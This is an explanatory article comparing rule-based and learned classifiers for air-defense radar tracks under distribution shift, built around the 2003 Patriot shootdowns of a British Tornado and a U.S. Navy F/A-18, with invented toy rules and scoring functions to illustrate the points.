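# Rule-based and learned classification of air-defense tracks under distribution shift

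## How an air-defense system decides what a track is

Ground-based air defense uses radar and missiles to find and shoot down aircraft, drones and missiles before they reach the troops, cities or bases it protects. A radar sends out pulses and picks up the echoes. When echoes from one object keep arriving, a computer joins them into a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, speed, height and heading. A new track doesn't identify the object, so a person or a program has to work out what it is, usually within seconds and often from little more than the way it moves.

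Air defenders make two decisions about a track. Classification is deciding what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile (which homes on radar emissions and so threatens the battery itself). Identification is deciding whether it is friendly, hostile or unknown.

The classifier can be rule-based, with explicit tests and thresholds that people write, or learned, with a decision function that a computer fits to labeled examples. People disagree about which deserves more trust, and some think that the crew, the communications and the orders around the classifier matter more than either. Much of the argument goes back to 2003, when the programmed rules of Patriot, an American air-defense system, misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile and a battery shot it down.

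### From echo to engagement

Patriot entered service in 1984. Its basic fighting unit, the firing battery, has one radar, up to eight launchers and a control station on a truck. Two people sit at consoles in that station. One starts and monitors engagements, and the other makes sure the battery does not fire at friendly aircraft.

The most detailed public account of how the software reaches a decision is the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual that the Army cleared for public release in 1994. It divides an engagement into nine steps, from search to checking whether the target is destroyed. The Army has upgraded the software several times since 1987, so the manual describes the original logic and may be wrong about today's details.

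Once the radar holds a stable track in its search sector, the battery reports it to battalion headquarters, where a computer tries to match it with tracks from other batteries and sends back any identification history. The battery's computer then scores the track to identify it. A track gains points for behaving as a friendly aircraft should, for example by keeping to a safe-passage corridor or answering a coded radio challenge. It loses points for coming out of hostile airspace or for jamming. Every few seconds the computer turns the total into a label such as friend, assumed friend, unknown or hostile. The Army set the point values in advance, with separate sets for peacetime, heightened alert and war, and put the numbers in a classified companion volume.

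The label then determines whether the computer may engage the track automatically. The computer never engages a friend automatically. It may engage an unknown only where commanders have declared "weapons free", and a hostile track where they have declared "weapons free" or "weapons tight". Under "weapons hold" it engages nothing automatically. For each eligible track, the computer checks whether any defended site is in danger and how many seconds remain before a launch would come too late. It ranks the threats in a queue, which it re-sorts every second.

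Classification plays little part in the 1987 sequence, which the Army wrote mainly with aircraft in mind. A later handbook, the U.S. Army's *FM 44-100-2*, lists target classification and target identification as separate functions of the Patriot radar. But the two depend on each other, as the toy rule below shows.

Patriot can run the last part of this chain in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person authorizes each engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on and around Patriot for more than 35 years, draws this distinction in *Patriot Wars*. He describes automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which an operator can influence the engagement logic. The mode exists mainly for ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to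 take part in each step.

In both automatic and semi-automatic modes, the computer normally proposes the track's label. The Army made automatic identification the preferred setting in 1987 on the grounds that it was faster and more consistent than manual identification. Operators can overrule the label, but someone who presses the engage button in semi-automatic mode is usually approving a judgment the software has already made.

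### IFF, and what silence means

In identification friend or foe, or IFF, an interrogator on the ground or in another aircraft sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should send back the right reply. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the inquiry into the 2003 shootdown, describes five modes that can work in parallel or alone. Mode 1 is an unencrypted code, and all the Coalition aircraft in Iraq used it. Mode 4 is encrypted, so a valid reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Patriot's computer labels any track that gives a valid Mode 4 reply a "true friend", even when operators are identifying tracks by hand, and operators cannot assign that label themselves. The American military has since moved to another encrypted mode, Mode 5, which addresses known shortcomings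 of Mode 4, according to *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a report from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. One improvement, Asia Times reported, is that the code changes every few seconds instead of once a day.

A missing IFF reply does not show that a track is hostile because, as the same news report points out, IFF can positively identify only friends. Enemy aircraft and missiles do not reply, but neither does a friendly aircraft if its transponder is dead or the battery asks only in a mode that the aircraft cannot answer. Replies can also arrive garbled, which is common enough that the 1987 software had an alert for it. In the Tornado's case, the British inquiry found both that the aircraft's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about and that the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded.

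### A toy rule

Patriot's real thresholds for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile are not public. The Ministry of Defence says only that the criteria combine a flight profile with other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The rule below has the same form, but all its numbers are invented.

The rule labels a track an anti-radiation missile if it passes all four tests. Here is one track going through it:

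| Test | Threshold | This track | Passes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | at least 250 m/s | 270 m/s | yes |
| Rate of descent | at least 30 m/s | 40 m/s | yes |
| Heading | within 10° of the line to the radar | 6° off | yes |
| IFF | no valid reply | no reply | yes |

The track passes all four tests, so the rule labels it "anti-radiation missile". But the object could be a friendly jet with a broken transponder, descending to land at an airfield behind the battery. The rule cannot distinguish the two because it uses only four readings, and the jet's readings fit. With a working transponder, the jet would have failed the last test and not received the label. If the pilot levels off ten seconds later, the track fails the descent test and loses the label, but the battery may already have fired.

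The IFF test checks whether an object is friendly, but the rule uses it to help decide what the object is. Missiles carry no transponder, so they all pass the test by not replying. The test is useful only to the extent that friendly aircraft reliably fail it by replying.

The toy rule also ignores by how much a track passes each test, so a track at 251 m/s passes the speed test just as one at 900 m/s does. Lowering the speed threshold catches more kinds of missile but also misclassifies more aircraft as missiles. Patriot's designers based its criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, so the criteria were, in the Ministry's words, "very broad".

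### Replacing the tests with a fitted function

The points system for identification looks a little like machine learning because it adds fixed weights to a running total. A classifier is learned, though, only if its weights come from training data.

To build a learned classifier, engineers first collect training data from many past or simulated tracks, each with its measurements and a label for what the object really was. They choose a general form of function with adjustable numbers, and a computer adjusts those numbers to make the function's average error on the examples as small as possible. The machine-learning paper *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) describes this standard method as minimizing the average training loss, where "loss" is a penalty for each wrong or partly wrong answer.

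A very small learned classifier for the same four readings might compute a score like this, again with invented numbers:

z = −9 + 0.02 × speed + 0.05 × descent − 0.2 × degrees off the line to the radar + 3 if there is no IFF reply

and then squeeze it into a number between 0 and 1 with p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). For the jet above, z = −9 + 5.4 + 2 − 1.2 + 3 = 0.2, so p is about 0.55. With a valid IFF reply the 3 drops out and p falls to about 0.06. A track at 600 m/s, descending at 100 m/s and 2° off the line without replying, comes out above 0.999.

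Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty over all the examples. One common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, so a score of 0.55 gives a penalty of 0.60 if the object was a missile and 0.80 if it was an aircraft. The computer shifts the weights slightly to lower the average, and repeats this until the average stops falling. A neural network works the same way with far more weights, arranged in layers, and it can take in much more than four readings, such as the detailed shape of the radar echo.

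The p in this example is a confidence score. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which the network outputs a probability for each class and the label is the class with the highest probability. The jet at 0.55 would therefore be labeled "missile", as it was under the rule, but a commander who required 0.9 before firing would have held back. Even with a learned classifier, a person still has to choose that threshold.

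A score of 0.55 does not necessarily mean a 55 percent chance. A classifier is calibrated when its scores match the true probabilities across the range of scores. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines the strictest version as stated probability equal to true probability for every class. Engineers can check calibration on recorded data, but this does not establish whether the classifier will stay calibrated in a different place or against a different enemy.

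### Distribution shift

A learned classifier is based on the recordings it was trained on, and a rule-based classifier is based on the missiles and aircraft its writers had in mind. Distribution shift is a difference between those cases and the ones the classifier is used on.

In covariate shift, the distribution of the measurements, P(X), changes, while the probability of each true class given the measurements, P(Y | X), stays the same. A given set of readings is as likely to come from a missile as before, but the system now receives different readings. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. Accuracy can drop even though the right answers have not changed, because minimizing average loss makes a model accurate where training examples are dense. Where they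 are sparse, errors add little to the average loss, so the fitted function can take almost any shape, and the new cases may fall in those regions.

In label shift, the mix of classes, P(Y), changes between training and deployment, but the distribution of measurements within each class, P(X | Y), stays the same. A learned classifier's scores depend on the training mix, so a classifier trained on equal numbers of missiles and aircraft will score "missile" too high where nearly every track is an aircraft. Bayes' theorem gives a correction, which is to multiply each class's score by the ratio of its new share to its old share and rescale so that the scores sum to one. This works only if someone can estimate the new shares.

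The vocabulary varies from paper to paper. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift. It also reports the criticism that assuming only covariate shift or only label shift is too simple for many ordinary tasks. For instance, if friendly jets begin landing at a new airfield behind the battery, the readings change, and so does the chance that a fast descending track is a missile, so the case fits neither definition exactly. An entirely new kind of object may also appear, for which the classifier has no label.

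Distribution shift can defeat a written rule as well as a learned classifier, even though the rule has no training data. Suppose an enemy introduces a slow drone that homes on radar. It flies at 50 m/s, descends at 20 m/s, points straight at the battery and gives no IFF reply. The toy rule doesn't label it a missile because it fails the speed and descent tests. The toy learned function gives z = −4 and p of about 0.02, so it confidently classifies the drone as not a missile. Both miss it because nobody considered slow radar-homing weapons when setting the thresholds or assembling the training set.

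Hawley says a systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told him that Patriot's rule-based engagement logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down ballistic missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many kinds of aircraft, where classification and identification errors are much more likely. Hawley calls the borrowed algorithms "brittle", meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. His evidence for their origin is that one remembered conversation, but the two settings differ even if the account is wrong.

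### Four things to ask about a failure

Arguments about rules and learned classifiers often depend on whether a failure was "understandable" or "predictable", and those words can refer to at least four different properties.

A failure is traceable if investigators can work out afterwards which condition or input produced it. For the toy rule, a log of the four readings is enough. The toy learned function is nearly as easy to trace, because investigators can list what each reading added to the score (5.4 for speed, 3 for the silent transponder). Larger models are harder to trace, because engineers can replay an input through a network with millions of weights and get the same wrong answer, but they can't get a short list of reasons from the replay.

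A failure is foreseeable if someone with the available information could have worked it out beforehand. Anyone who had the toy rule and the landing procedure for the airfield behind the battery could have seen that a jet with a dead transponder passes all four tests. People can't work out a large network's failures by hand in this way, so they have to probe the network with test cases, and they can miss failures in conditions they didn't think to test.

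Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the Army's reliance on automation in air defense. He recalls that after the 2003 shootdowns, a senior technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him the paper "predicted everything that happened to Patriot during OIF" (Operation Iraqi Freedom, the invasion of Iraq). He also says the Army had seen similar incidents in operational tests and did not act on them. This is his own account, and the paper was about people and automation in general, so it is better evidence that someone foresaw the general pattern of failure than that someone foresaw a Tornado passing a particular classification test.

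A failure is bounded if there is a justified limit on how often it can happen or how bad it can get. Theorists try to prove such limits for learned classifiers. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) aims to set an upper limit on a model's error in new conditions, using its error in the old ones plus a measure of how much the conditions have changed. The limit is only as good as that measure, and in a war nobody has data from the new conditions in advance.

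Reading a rule is not enough to bound its error rate. The toy rule's text determines exactly which tracks will be labeled missiles, but how many of those will be friendly depends on how often friendly aircraft descend toward the battery at that speed without replying. Someone would have to get that count from traffic records.

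## What investigators could trace in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing three people. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait, and the second, about ten days later, was a U.S. Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in central Iraq. The usual explanation for both losses, that Patriot's programmed rules mistook an aircraft for a missile, fits the Tornado well. The F/A-18's loss probably began one step earlier, with a track for a missile that did not exist.

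### The loss of Tornado ZG710

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003. The ground crew had tested its IFF before engine start and found it working. On the way back, the pilot and navigator confirmed that the IFF switches were in the right position. The pilot had just begun to descend toward the base when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet, killing both crew members instantly.

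The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when, according to the Ministry of Defence, their screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They interrogated the track and got no reply. The track now met all the classification criteria, and the rules of engagement allowed a battery to fire on an anti-radiation missile in self-defense, so the crew launched.

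Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The British inquiry put it at about one minute. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which is compatible with the British figure. But *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the U.S. Army's program for fitting equipment to soldiers, gives less than ten seconds. Hawley's team read the American inquiry documents, some of them classified, so he may have had grounds for the figure, but he doesn't state them. The British figure is safer to use because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries.

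### Eight contributory factors

The RAF's Board of Inquiry worked in parallel with the U.S. Army's investigators and shared information with them. It listed eight contributory factors.

| Factor | What the board found |
| --- | --- |
| Classification criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Much too broad for the known threat from Iraq |
| Rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles | Not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft |
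| Firing doctrine and crew training | Crews learned to react quickly and engage early, and trained on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms |
| Autonomous operation of the battery | Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighboring battery |
| Patriot IFF procedures | The battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded |
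| The Tornado's own IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about |
| Aircraft routing and airspace control | The return procedures took no account of where the batteries stood |
| Orders and instructions | Guidance for aircrew flying without IFF was misleading |

The finding on classification criteria matters most for the argument about rules, because thresholds low enough to catch every type of missile in the world also classify more aircraft as missiles, as with the toy rule. If the rule tests each reading separately, it also accepts combinations that no real missile has, such as the speed of one type with the shallow descent of another. An aircraft coming in to land can match one of these combinations.

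The board thought the programmers should have written "much tauter" criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. Under the toy rule, if every known Iraqi missile flew at 500 m/s or more, the Army could have raised the speed threshold from 250 to 500 m/s, and a jet at 270 m/s would not have met it. The higher threshold would also have missed any slower missile that nobody knew Iraq had bought.

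This was distribution shift, because the programmers had written the criteria for missiles from around the world, while the battery in Kuwait faced only Iraqi missiles and a stream of returning friendly jets. The computer applied the criteria as written. The Ministry published neither the thresholds nor the list of Iraqi missiles, so outsiders can't check how much tighter the criteria could safely have been. The board called the criteria a contributory factor, which is a weaker claim than saying that tighter criteria would have excluded ZG710.

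The inquiry into the Tornado shootdown concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the aircraft's classification as a missile and the engagement. This follows almost directly from the classification rule, since a missing reply was one of its criteria. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would "probably" have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. This claim is weaker because it depends on how the Tornado would have flown over the next minute or so, and on how soon its readings would have stopped meeting the criteria. The crew also could not safely have waited if the missile had been real.

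The finding on Mode 1 is less certain. The board held that the battery's lack of Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, but its best explanation for why the Tornado did not respond was a power supply failure in the IFF that might not show up in the cockpit. If that failure disabled the whole transponder, a battery with the right codes would have received no Mode 1 reply either. The board could not determine which fault had occurred. It found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any interrogation during the mission, although a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had logged no problem.

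U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that a transponder failure had led Patriot to misidentify the jet, and that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" without negligence, as reported in American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British agreed about the transponder and the crew's compliance with the rules, but they also blamed Patriot's classification criteria. These accounts don't conflict on the facts. The misclassification required both a matching flight profile and a missing transponder reply, so which one someone calls the cause depends on which they think should have been different.

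One later finding supports the British emphasis. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, judged that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq and that many training exercises had already shown the same weakness. Classification therefore depended more on the flight profile.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders ordered batteries to switch their launchers to standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley (2017) thinks commanders wanted a second check before any engagement.

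Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back toward the carrier *Kitty Hawk* when Patriot reported a ballistic missile. Hawley writes that the track was false and attributes it to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer running the air battle from the battalion's command center, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only that the batteries prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired at the track without further human action. Hawley believes the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under the pressure of the moment.

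The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that destroys its target by colliding with it and switches on its seeker for the final approach. It was flying toward a ballistic missile that did not exist when its seeker picked up the F/A-18. Hawley has never believed that the launch crew knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft.

If he is right, the classification rule may have worked as intended over Karbala, where the computer labeled a track that moved like a ballistic missile as a ballistic missile. ZG710, by contrast, was a real object whose own flight path met the criteria for a missile. Better criteria for telling aircraft from missiles would not have helped much over Karbala, because the mistake was already in the track.

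Central Command's public summary gives a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for a missile and notified the command center, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that it was the target. The agreement made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command center ordered a launch. Central Command did not explain how operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile. Hawley's account offers a possible reason, but it rests on a brief remark by one well-placed expert, and Hawley's own 2007 review used the usual shorthand of a "misclassified" F/A-18.

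Accounts also differ on whether the soldiers were at fault. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the released summary gave no details. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch. Hawley calls that hindsight bias and says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

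### Postol's ghost targets

Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had criticized Patriot's record in the 1991 Gulf War, proposed other Patriot radars as the source of interference. His short slide deck, *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, sets out the geometry.

A radar finds distance by timing an echo. If a pulse takes t seconds to go out and return, the object is c × t / 2 away, where c is the speed of light. Suppose two radars in the same operating mode are following the same aircraft. The first radar receives its own echo and then, slightly later, an echo of the second radar's pulse. If it treats the later echo as its own, it calculates the position of a second object farther away. The size of the error depends on when the second radar sent its pulse and on how much longer that pulse's path was.

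Postol's worked example uses a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, in which light travels 30 km. Halving that distance for the round trip puts the ghost 15 km behind the real aircraft. The late echo still comes from the aircraft's direction, so the ghost lies on the same line of sight, farther out and therefore higher. A jet 30 km away at a height of 9 km would produce a ghost 45 km away at 13.5 km. The ghost would also seem to cross the radar's view faster, since the same change of angle covers more ground at a greater distance. If the delay stayed constant, a jet crossing at 270 m/s would have a ghost crossing at 405 m/s. Postol argues that for some aircraft heights and radar spacings, the ghost's altitude, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile.

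This would reconcile Hawley's account with Central Command's. Under this theory, there was no missile, but the track came from the aircraft's own echoes. MIT Technology Review describes the last step in Postol's theory as crews linking the false target to a real aircraft nearby. The theory would also weaken the corroboration that impressed the operators, because two batteries receiving each other's pulses do not provide independent evidence.

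Postol's theory remains a guess, as he acknowledges in his paper's title. He estimated the positions of the batteries from an Army briefing slide, and his diagrams don't establish whether Patriot's radars could tell their own pulses from a neighbor's. He offered the theory for both shootdowns, but it fits the Tornado badly because the British board found that the aircraft's actual flight profile met the criteria. He had earlier suggested, in April 2003, that the trouble lay in how Patriot interpreted IFF signals, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. The same article judged a broken transponder an unlikely explanation because there had been three friendly-fire incidents, but the board later concluded that one was part of the explanation for the Tornado.

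### How far each failure can be traced

The Defense Science Board's task force studied Patriot's performance from August 2003 to June 2004 and heard from Army, Air Force and Central Command investigators. It also looked at a third incident, in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery without hurting anyone, as the U.S. Army (2004) later confirmed. In its summary, the task force warns that there is "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". The warning covers the incidents together, but the evidence for the Tornado is clearly better.

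Even with a written rule, investigators could not immediately say which criteria the Tornado had met. Four months after the loss, Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) repeated a report that the aircraft had missed the zone set aside for returning friendly aircraft, and described an early Army lessons-learned document that stated no causes. Other press accounts blamed the crew for leaving the IFF off. The British board's findings, which the Ministry published fourteen months after the shootdown, contradicted both stories. The board needed the data recorder and the witnesses to establish that ZG710 had followed the published speed and height procedures and that the navigator had not disabled the IFF.

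Part of that record may never have existed for the F/A-18 shootdown. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had lived with the battalion before and during the early invasion, found that none of its electronic data recorders had been working. In *Blue On Blue* (2004), he reports that soldiers had often complained about recorders breaking down and a shortage of spares, and he calls an accurate reconstruction "nearly impossible". He had left the battery before the shootdown and relied on unnamed sources for his account of that night. Still, the task force's schedule lists an "additional assessment" of the F/A-18 incident as late as March 2004, which suggests that the first explanation had not satisfied everyone.

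Patriot's rules were readable for both the March and April shootdowns, but tracing a classification also requires a log of the radar readings. Investigators can trace the F/A-18's loss in April with some confidence from the launcher order onward. For the steps before that, they have the label and a plausible account of interference, but no public record of the radar data that could confirm that account.

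### What tests had shown before the war

Both kinds of failure were foreseeable. For the Tornado, someone could have made the same check as for the toy rule, but the information was split between the Army, which had the classification criteria and the positions of its batteries, and the people planning air operations, who had the return procedures. The board found that communication and planning had broken down, and it recommended closer coordination.

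The Army also had direct evidence that Patriot misclassified tracks. Hawley's 2007 review, which drew on inquiry documents, interviews and two decades of test reports, describes a series of operational tests that exposed the problem. Software upgrades did not fully fix it, and information about it did not reach operator training or tactics. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the known errors, but nobody tested whether they could. When tests exposed human difficulties, reviewers commonly filed them as isolated training issues to fix later, and most went unfixed. Hawley also criticizes his own professional community, which makes the review more credible than one that blames only the software's builders.

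According to the Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, a Joint Forces Command spokesperson said that Patriot had also targeted friendly aircraft "on two occasions" in a March 2000 evaluation, and that an April 2002 exercise had included simulated engagements of friendly forces. The cause might have been misclassification, failed IFF, or a crew's mistake, and these incidents don't show which. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, raised the first two possibilities in the same article and doubted whether the software had been written properly to tell an aircraft from a missile.

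According to an internal Army report that Riggs cites, a battery in Jordan saw false ballistic missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs witnessed one case at a camp in Kuwait. Soldiers were following what appeared to be an incoming missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst in shouting at them not to shoot. The soldiers later told Riggs that they had nearly brought down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer on site could not reproduce the false tracks for practice, so the battalion knew that they occurred but not when to expect the next one.

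### Whether the crews could have caught the errors

A failure is detectable if the people on duty can recognize it in time to stop it. A traceable failure may not be detectable, because investigators have months and the crews had seconds or minutes.

Most of the clues that the Tornado was friendly were outside the control station. ZG710 was flying as one of a pair, and The Cove reports that the other aircraft's IFF was working. A battery with full communications could have known about both the other aircraft and the wider flow of returning jets. The British board thought a crew with that information would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft without working IFF. Inside the station, the crew had a symbol and a failed interrogation, and they had been trained to trust the system.

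On the night of the F/A-18's loss, two Patriot crews saw similar displays but had different amounts of time to respond. Riggs's sources say that the forward battery, Echo, had a convincing track with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself. Operators could call up a page of track data that included speed, but Echo fired before anyone checked it. About 100 miles to the south, the symbol for White's lead aircraft changed from unknown to ballistic missile on the screens of another battery, Alpha. Alpha's officers were ordered to launch, but they checked the flight data and did not fire.

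Alpha's experience complicates the interference account. A ghost that moved like a missile should have had missile-like flight data too, so the extra check might have reassured the officers instead of stopping them. If the data exposed the mistake, the computer may have labeled a recognizable aircraft track as a missile, which is closer to the usual summary. The lead aircraft's track may instead have had a different fault from White's. The public evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations because the sources are unnamed and there are no recordings. Hawley's explanation remains the best available for White's aircraft, mainly because he had access to the inquiries.

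### How often it could have happened

Nobody had a justified limit on how often either failure would occur. For the Tornado, the traffic could in principle be counted, because the routes were published and the flights, 41,000 sorties in all, were scheduled. But estimating the share of aircraft with silent transponders, and the share of those whose flight met the missile criteria, required tests under local conditions. A limit would have been even harder to set for false ballistic missiles. If Postol's mechanism was at work, their rate depended on the distances between radars, which changed as the batteries advanced toward Baghdad.

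Hawley similarly writes in his 2017 account that specialists in his field are very good at predicting the kinds of errors an automated system and its crew will make, but very weak at predicting how many will occur and when. The pre-war tests support both points, as they revealed wrong engagements but did not give commanders a rate they could apply to Kuwait.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from engaging anything without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Patriot did not fire again during the invasion, so it shot down no more friendly aircraft, regardless of its error rate. The restriction was risky because a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for a battery to ask permission, but Iraq launched no more that Patriot needed to engage.

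## The case for explicit rules

The British board could eventually explain why Patriot's computer labeled the Tornado a missile, and people who prefer explicit rules value such explanations highly. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made this point in its April 2026 paper *Hands on the Trigger*, writing that in older systems such as Patriot, "a given input produces a given output, and engineers can trace why". ARI concedes that these systems have had tragic accidents, but it calls their logic "retrospectively legible". Machine-learning systems get their decision rules from training, and ARI argues that nobody can reliably predict what they will do outside the conditions they were trained for.

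ARI wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds of human decision time before an autonomous lethal engagement, with exceptions for urgent defense. It contrasts older and newer software to show why the newer software needs more oversight, not to defend rule-based classifiers as such. Still, the contrast contains most of the case for rules.

The claim that rules give the same output for the same input is the weakest part of the case for them. A trained network with fixed weights normally does this too. And a repeatable rule can still label the same aircraft differently from night to night, because its radar readings vary slightly even on its usual route. The advantage of rules must come from what people can do with a rule they can read, such as checking it for mistakes and repairing it.

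### A rule as a region

A track can be plotted as a point on a graph whose axes are speed, height and rate of descent. The point traces a curve as the aircraft flies. The toy rule's speed and descent tests mark off the block of this space where speed is at least 250 m/s and rate of descent is at least 30 m/s. The rule has no height test, so the block extends to every height. A height test would add a floor or a ceiling.

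An air planner can compare a landing procedure with this block before anyone flies the procedure. Suppose the procedure allows speeds up to 280 m/s and descent rates up to 40 m/s. Two blocks overlap exactly when their ranges overlap on every axis. The procedure's ranges overlap this block's on every axis, so some permitted approaches fall in the missile region. If the procedure capped the speed at 240 m/s, the planner would know, without testing any approaches, that no permitted approach falls in that region.

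The planner can also work out how long a particular jet would be at risk of being labeled a missile. Suppose it starts down from 6,000 m at 280 m/s, descends at a steady 40 m/s, and slows evenly to 240 m/s by 3,000 m. The descent takes 75 seconds, and the jet drops below 250 m/s after about 56 seconds, at a height of 3,750 m. If its transponder were dead and it were heading for the radar, it would carry the missile label for those 56 seconds.

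Whether the jet is heading for the radar depends on where the battery is. A jet 40 km away passes the heading test if its course would take it within about 7 km of the radar (40 × sin 10°). A planner with a map could therefore change the route, or ask the Army to move the battery.

A tester can also check with little effort that the software follows the written rule. The toy rule has four thresholds, so this takes eight tracks, one just above and one just below each threshold, with the other readings passing. The check can't show that the thresholds are good.

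Small learned classifiers share these advantages. The toy learned function is a weighted sum, so its highest score for any approach the procedure permits comes at the extremes of 280 m/s, a 40 m/s descent, a heading straight at the radar, and no reply. There, z = 1.6 and p is about 0.83. A network with millions of weights, however, has no short list of extremes to check, and engineers need special tools to put any limit on its scores.

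### Tightening one threshold

Once someone finds a friendly jet inside the region, they can change the rule. The table shows how the original toy rule and two possible repairs classify five invented tracks, all heading for the radar without an IFF reply.

| Track | Speed | Descent | Original rule | Speed threshold raised to 300 m/s | Descent threshold raised to 50 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
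| Jet returning to land | 270 m/s | 40 m/s | missile | not a missile | not a missile |
| Jet hurrying home | 310 m/s | 35 m/s | missile | missile | not a missile |
| Fast missile, steep dive | 700 m/s | 150 m/s | missile | missile | missile |
| Slow missile | 280 m/s | 60 m/s | missile | not a missile | missile |
| Fast missile, shallow approach | 600 m/s | 35 m/s | missile | missile | not a missile |

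Raising the speed threshold corrects the first jet's label, but the rule then misses the slow missile and still labels the jet hurrying home a missile. Raising the descent threshold corrects both jets' labels, but the rule then misses the missile on a shallow descent. Each change introduces an error, but the programmer knows in advance which tracks it could affect. For example, raising the speed threshold can change the labels only of tracks flying between 250 and 300 m/s.

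Changing a weight in a learned classifier has wider effects. If an engineer lowers the toy function's speed weight from 0.02 to 0.018, the first jet's p falls from 0.55 to about 0.42 and the jet is no longer labeled a missile. But the score of every other moving track also falls, by an amount that grows with its speed. Someone would have to recheck them all to see which labels had changed.

A better repair than either in the table keeps both original thresholds and also requires a track to either fly at 400 m/s or more or descend at 50 m/s or more. The rule then excludes both jets and still catches all three missiles. The new condition removes only the corner of the missile region where the jets were, which is roughly what the British board wanted when it asked for tighter criteria. A missile flying at 350 m/s and descending at 40 m/s would now get through, so the programmer has to be fairly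 sure that the enemy has no such missile.

### Rules assume conditions too

One objection to rules concerns that reliance on knowledge of the enemy. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that automated systems apply patterns, and that in a truly new situation it doesn't matter whether a programmer wrote the pattern or a computer extracted it from data. Perhaps no known pattern fits, but the system will give an answer anyway. They were writing mainly about the fragility of machine learning, but their point also applies to Patriot. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles put catching every type in the world ahead of sparing jets with silent transponders, which proved to be the wrong choice over Kuwait.

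People can read the assumptions in a written rule and change them for local conditions. The U.S. Navy already does this with Aegis, its ship-based air-defense system. In *Trust in the Machine*, Montgomery (2019) describes how a ship's crew gets the characteristics of likely threats in a region before deploying and writes if/then rules for them, known as doctrine statements. These rules can use a track's position, course, speed, identity and IFF response, and crews should update them when the ship moves to another region. Montgomery, a Navy commander, describes what crews are supposed to do, not how often they do it, and a local rule depends on the accuracy of the intelligence behind it. Even so, adapting rules to each region is a practical answer to the problem the British board found.

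An enemy who learns an explicit rule can exploit it. ARI itself quotes the defense analyst Paul Scharre's warning that an autonomous system with predictable behavior is open to "behavioral hacking". An enemy who learned about the notch in the repaired toy rule could send a missile through it at 350 m/s. The Army guards against this with secrecy, which also keeps friendly planners from reading the rule. To check a rule against friendly flight profiles, an air force has to share it with the people who know those profiles and accept some risk of a leak.

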